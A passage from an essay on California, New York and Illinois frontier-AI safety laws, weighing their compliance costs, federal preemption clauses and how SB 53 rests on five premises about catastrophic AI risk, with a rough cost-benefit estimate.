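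Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national framework without federal action. Dougherty (2026) cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. A company that serves all three can use much of the same compliance framework in each and meet the shortest deadline everywhere. Its costs are therefore closer to those of the strictest law than to the sum of all three.

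The three statutes also prepare for a federal law. California and New York may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own if those are at least as strict. Illinois is stricter and will accept a federal system only if it includes independent audits. These clauses help only if federal rules leave the state laws in force. If Congress banned state rules without replacing them, the duties would end without any reduction in the danger.

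The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't override state law, and breaking a commitment made only under the accord carries no legal penalty. But if a company has also put the commitment in its published framework, California can fine the company for breaking it.

### SB 53 and the five premises

SB 53 depends on the five premises of the aggregation argument to very different degrees.

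1. **Many distinct pathways.** The law names three, but it would make sense with only one. Somebody who believes in AI-assisted pathogens and dismisses rogue AI could still vote for it.
2. **A small but real probability.** The legislature found only that there is "concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks. It left the work of assessing those risks to developers. This is a modest claim, and evidence of dangerous capabilities supports it better than it supports any particular percentage.
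3. **A substantial combined probability.** The law doesn't rely on this. It sets no total for the three pathways and doesn't add up the risks from different companies.
4. **A lower risk at acceptable cost.** Nearly everything depends on this premise.
5. **Respect for liberty.** The law makes large companies publish information and keep their own promises, and it leaves them free to release their models.

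The fourth premise can be tested with rough numbers. Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance, well above the industry's own guesses for the federal reporting rule proposed in 2024. Over ten years they would spend $500 million. California has about 40 million people, like the country in the earlier example, so a catastrophe that killed 20 million people worldwide would cost the state about $1 trillion. The law would break even for Californians if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, a sixtieth of the 3 per cent total. It would also break even if it prevented a single disaster with 50 deaths in those ten years, since 50 lives at $10 million each are worth $500 million.

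That standard is low, but disclosure meets it only if it changes somebody's behaviour. An employee might report a danger in time, a company might test more carefully because it has to publish a summary, or an early incident might lead the legislature to pass a stronger law. The first state report on safety incidents isn't due until 2027, so there is little evidence yet that any of this happens.

On the fifth premise, Rothbard would still object, because the companies have attacked nobody. Nozick's principle would require compensation only if the law took away something important, and a requirement to publish a document hardly does that. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is also fairly easy to meet, since a minister can defend disclosure without citing anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

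SB 1047 would have depended more on the second premise than a requirement to publish safety tests does, because a court can't decide whether a release poses an unreasonable risk without forming some view of how large the risk is. A company can publish its tests without agreeing with anyone about the odds of disaster.
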